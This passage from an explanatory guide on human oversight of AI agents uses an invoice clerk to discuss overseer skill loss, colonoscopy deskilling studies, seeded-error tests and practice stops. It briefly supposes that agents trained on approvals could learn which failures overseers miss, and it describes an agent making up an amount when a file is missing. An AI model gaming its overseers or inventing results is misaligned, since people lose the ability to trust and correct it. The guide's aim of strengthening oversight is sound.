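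If the company names only the clerk as responsible, it mostly shifts the blame to her. Several people can be responsible for the same failure, and some of them decide things that she can't, such as how many invoices she reviews and what the screen shows. The company should also name the people responsible for those decisions.

### The claim that oversight wears away skill

In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that even a well-prepared clerk may get worse at the job by doing it.

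People who check an agent's work do less of that work themselves. They have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and learn from unusual cases, so they gradually lose the skills they need to check the work. Beginners may never acquire those skills. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, overseers are then least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training may produce agents that write smoother, simpler summaries, which would make overseers even less likely to look closely. Agents might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Nobody has yet shown that this happens with approvals of agents' actions.

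Much of the paper's evidence is about people who used AI to help with a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised an agent. Reports from programmers who review agents' code are closer to supervision, but they are mostly the programmers' own impressions.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known direct measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

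Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and had it active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

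| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

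The last row of the table is a reason for caution. With the AI on, the doctors found less than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. If the AI helps and only their unaided skill had declined, they should have found at least as much. They may have lost more skill than the AI made up for, but the patients or the working conditions may also have changed.

Working conditions certainly changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed even after the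 adjustment. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those early rates had been high by chance.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. Such a lapse of attention would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

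A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
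|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the AI. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, a drop from 28% to about 23% would still fit the data.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once people stop using the AI. An overseer who works with an agent every day and suddenly has to manage without it is more like the Polish doctors.

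An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, which followed more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years and also found no decline in unaided work. The study covered a single centre, and some of the AI's developers were on the study team. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may also have improved for other reasons over such a long time.

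Sánchez treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation, which seems right. There is little evidence so far of lasting skill loss, but a short-term decline is a real possibility in people who still use AI on other days. None of these studies involved an AI agent. A colonoscopist using AI still does most of the examination herself, so people who hand a whole task to an agent could lose more skill.

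### Whether people will adapt or tools will improve

Mitchell and colleagues answer the likely objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages to judge, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a long plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and point to the growing number of users who report trouble staying attentive.

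The Norwegian trial supports the objection more strongly than this reply suggests, at least for a tool that stays the same. Self-reports can't show how much skill people lose. But the argument about speed is hard to dismiss, because a clerk who has learned an agent's typical mistakes may have to start again after the next update.

The other objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and recommend some of these tools. But a person needs sound judgement to use an explanation, and no display can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. The experiments in "Checking that explanations are true and useful" support both sides. A path drawn on a maze made errors easy to see, while a tidier record of an agent's steps did little to help people find them.

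A company can act before researchers settle this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The clerk could spend perhaps an hour or two each week processing 30 invoices by hand. This would keep her in practice, and if her score on those invoices fell, the company would have a warning that she is losing the ability to check the agent.

### How to test with seeded errors

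The most direct test of oversight is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and count how many the overseer finds. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this but offer no results from offices that have tried it. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used the same idea in a test environment. For the invoice company, a test could go as follows:

1. Someone outside the accounts team collects errors from past mistakes and known frauds, and rates each as easy or hard before the test begins.
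2. The payment software keeps a list of the planted payments and refuses to send them, whatever the clerk or the agent does. The company checks this block with a payment of one cent.
3. The company plants the errors at unpredictable times and seldom enough that they don't change how alert the clerk is. One a day is probably plenty.
4. It counts how many planted errors she stops and how many sound invoices she blocks. For the second figure, somebody has to confirm that those invoices really were sound.
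5. It tells her the result soon afterwards, so that she can learn from a miss.

The company can test the agent in a similar way by giving it a task that it can't complete, such as paying an invoice whose file somebody has deleted. The agent should report the missing file. If it makes up an amount instead, its other reports may also contain made-up information.

Without seeded errors, a company might try to judge its clerk by how often she refuses. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft framework for testing agents at banks, would reject a bank's claims about an agent's level of autonomy if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". But a low refusal rate can't show that by itself, because it depends on the agent as well as the person:

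| Invented case, 1,000 invoices | Wrong invoices | Clerk refuses | Wrong payments that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive clerk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worse agent, inattentive clerk | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Both clerks refuse 0.1% of invoices. Only a test with known errors can tell them apart.

### How many errors to seed

Suppose the clerk catches 16 of 20 seeded errors. Her catch rate in the test is 80%, but with so few errors, luck plays a large part. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible rates is the Wilson interval:

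(*r* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

In this formula, *r* is the share she caught (0.8), *n* is the number of seeded errors (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 75% plus or minus 17 percentage points, or about 58% to 92%. The table shows what seeding 200 errors would add, and how much money the difference represents under the invented costs from "Choosing which actions need a person's approval".

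| Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Daily saving from reviewing all 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 1,500 to 3,200 euros |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 2,300 to 2,850 euros |

Twenty errors can be enough to show that review is worthwhile, which in this example requires a catch rate above 28%. The bottom of the first interval is well above that, and catching 10 of 20 would have been just enough to show this. But 20 errors can't distinguish a very good reviewer from a mediocre one, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of 84%.

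Using ten times as many errors makes the interval about three times narrower but takes ten times as long. At one error a day, 20 errors take four working weeks and 200 take 40, and by then the company may have a different agent. Four clerks together could get through 200 in ten weeks, but the result would apply to the team, not to any one clerk.

Detecting a change is even harder. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the company needs about 80 errors in each period. It also needs enough errors of each important type. If only five of the 200 errors are forged bank details, a high overall catch rate is almost no evidence that overseers catch forgeries.

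### Review times and a practice stop

Ordinary records can give an earlier warning than seeded errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether harder cases get more time, and whether people look up more information when the stakes rise. If the clerk spends 20 seconds on both a routine bill and one from a new supplier with foreign bank details, she probably isn't checking the second one properly. The company can also compare refusals on easy and difficult invoices.

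Each of these signs can have a harmless cause, since an experienced clerk gets faster and a better agent gives her less to refuse. The company should therefore also check how many of the seeded errors she catches. Shorter reviews mean she has become more efficient if she catches as many errors as before, but something is wrong if she catches fewer.

The company should also time how long it takes to stop the agent. The company plants a harmless duplicate payment without warning the clerk and times each stage of her response until the software confirms that the payment is on hold. She then pauses the agent. Somebody checks that any connected agents have stopped too and that no payment is stuck between the agent and the bank.

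One practice stop on a quiet morning is a poor guide to how a real emergency would go, so it is worth repeating at lunchtime, at the end of the month and when the usual clerk is on holiday. The slowest stop matters most, because a fault can occur while the clerk is away.

### The side effects of testing

All these measurements also monitor the clerk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the data to judge staff, and that Goodhart's law applies to measures of oversight too. If the clerk's bonus depends on her catch rate, she can raise that rate by refusing anything slightly unusual, and the designer's payment will be late again. If the company punishes misses, clerks have a reason to warn each other about the planted invoices.

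It would be better to tell staff that the company runs tests and what it records, but not when the tests will happen. The company can report results for the team and keep individual results out of decisions about pay. In the EU, these records are personal data about the clerks, so the GDPR also applies to them.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. For example, if the planted invoices always come from unfamiliar suppliers or have unusually round amounts, clerks may catch nearly all of them and still miss as many real errors as before. The company can check for this by comparing the test results with the real errors that suppliers' account statements later reveal. If clerks catch 95% of planted errors but only about half of the real ones, the company needs new test errors, preferably written by someone else.

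A more dangerous side effect is that the clerk may mistake a real fraud for a test and not phone the supplier. She should follow the same steps every time, and the software should wait until she has finished to reveal that an error was planted.

### What the results should change

The company should decide before the first test what it will do about a bad result. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain the result away, since every remedy costs money or slows the agent down.

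A single missed error is weak evidence of a problem, because even a clerk who catches 80% of errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one out of five. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a small enough disruption to offer after one miss, but the company should look for a pattern before changing the clerk's task or requiring retraining.

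| Pattern in the results | Probable reason | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks miss one type of error, even when they work by hand | They don't know how to recognise it | Retrain them on examples of that type |
| Clerks catch errors in the morning and miss them in the afternoon | They have too many requests or too few breaks | Send fewer requests and rotate the work |
| A practice stop finishes after the bank has collected the money | People can't intervene in time | Set tighter limits and hold payments for longer |
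| Rested, trained clerks with all the documents still miss costly errors | People can't judge this action reliably | Withdraw the agent's power to take it |

A good average shouldn't outweigh a serious weakness. The framework by Hsu and colleagues sets minimum results for safety, and an agent that misses any of them fails, however well it does its other work. Similarly, catching 95% of duplicate invoices doesn't make up for missing most forged bank details.

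Old test results also lose value when the system changes. Hsu and colleagues list model updates, new tools, wider access and weaker controls among the changes that can cancel or narrow an earlier assurance. After such a change, the invoice company should repeat the affected tests.

If clerks can't reliably spot forged bank details even with a phone call and all the documents in front of them, the company can stop using the agent for changes to bank details without switching it off entirely. It can require suppliers to confirm those changes through the bank and let the agent carry on matching invoices to orders.
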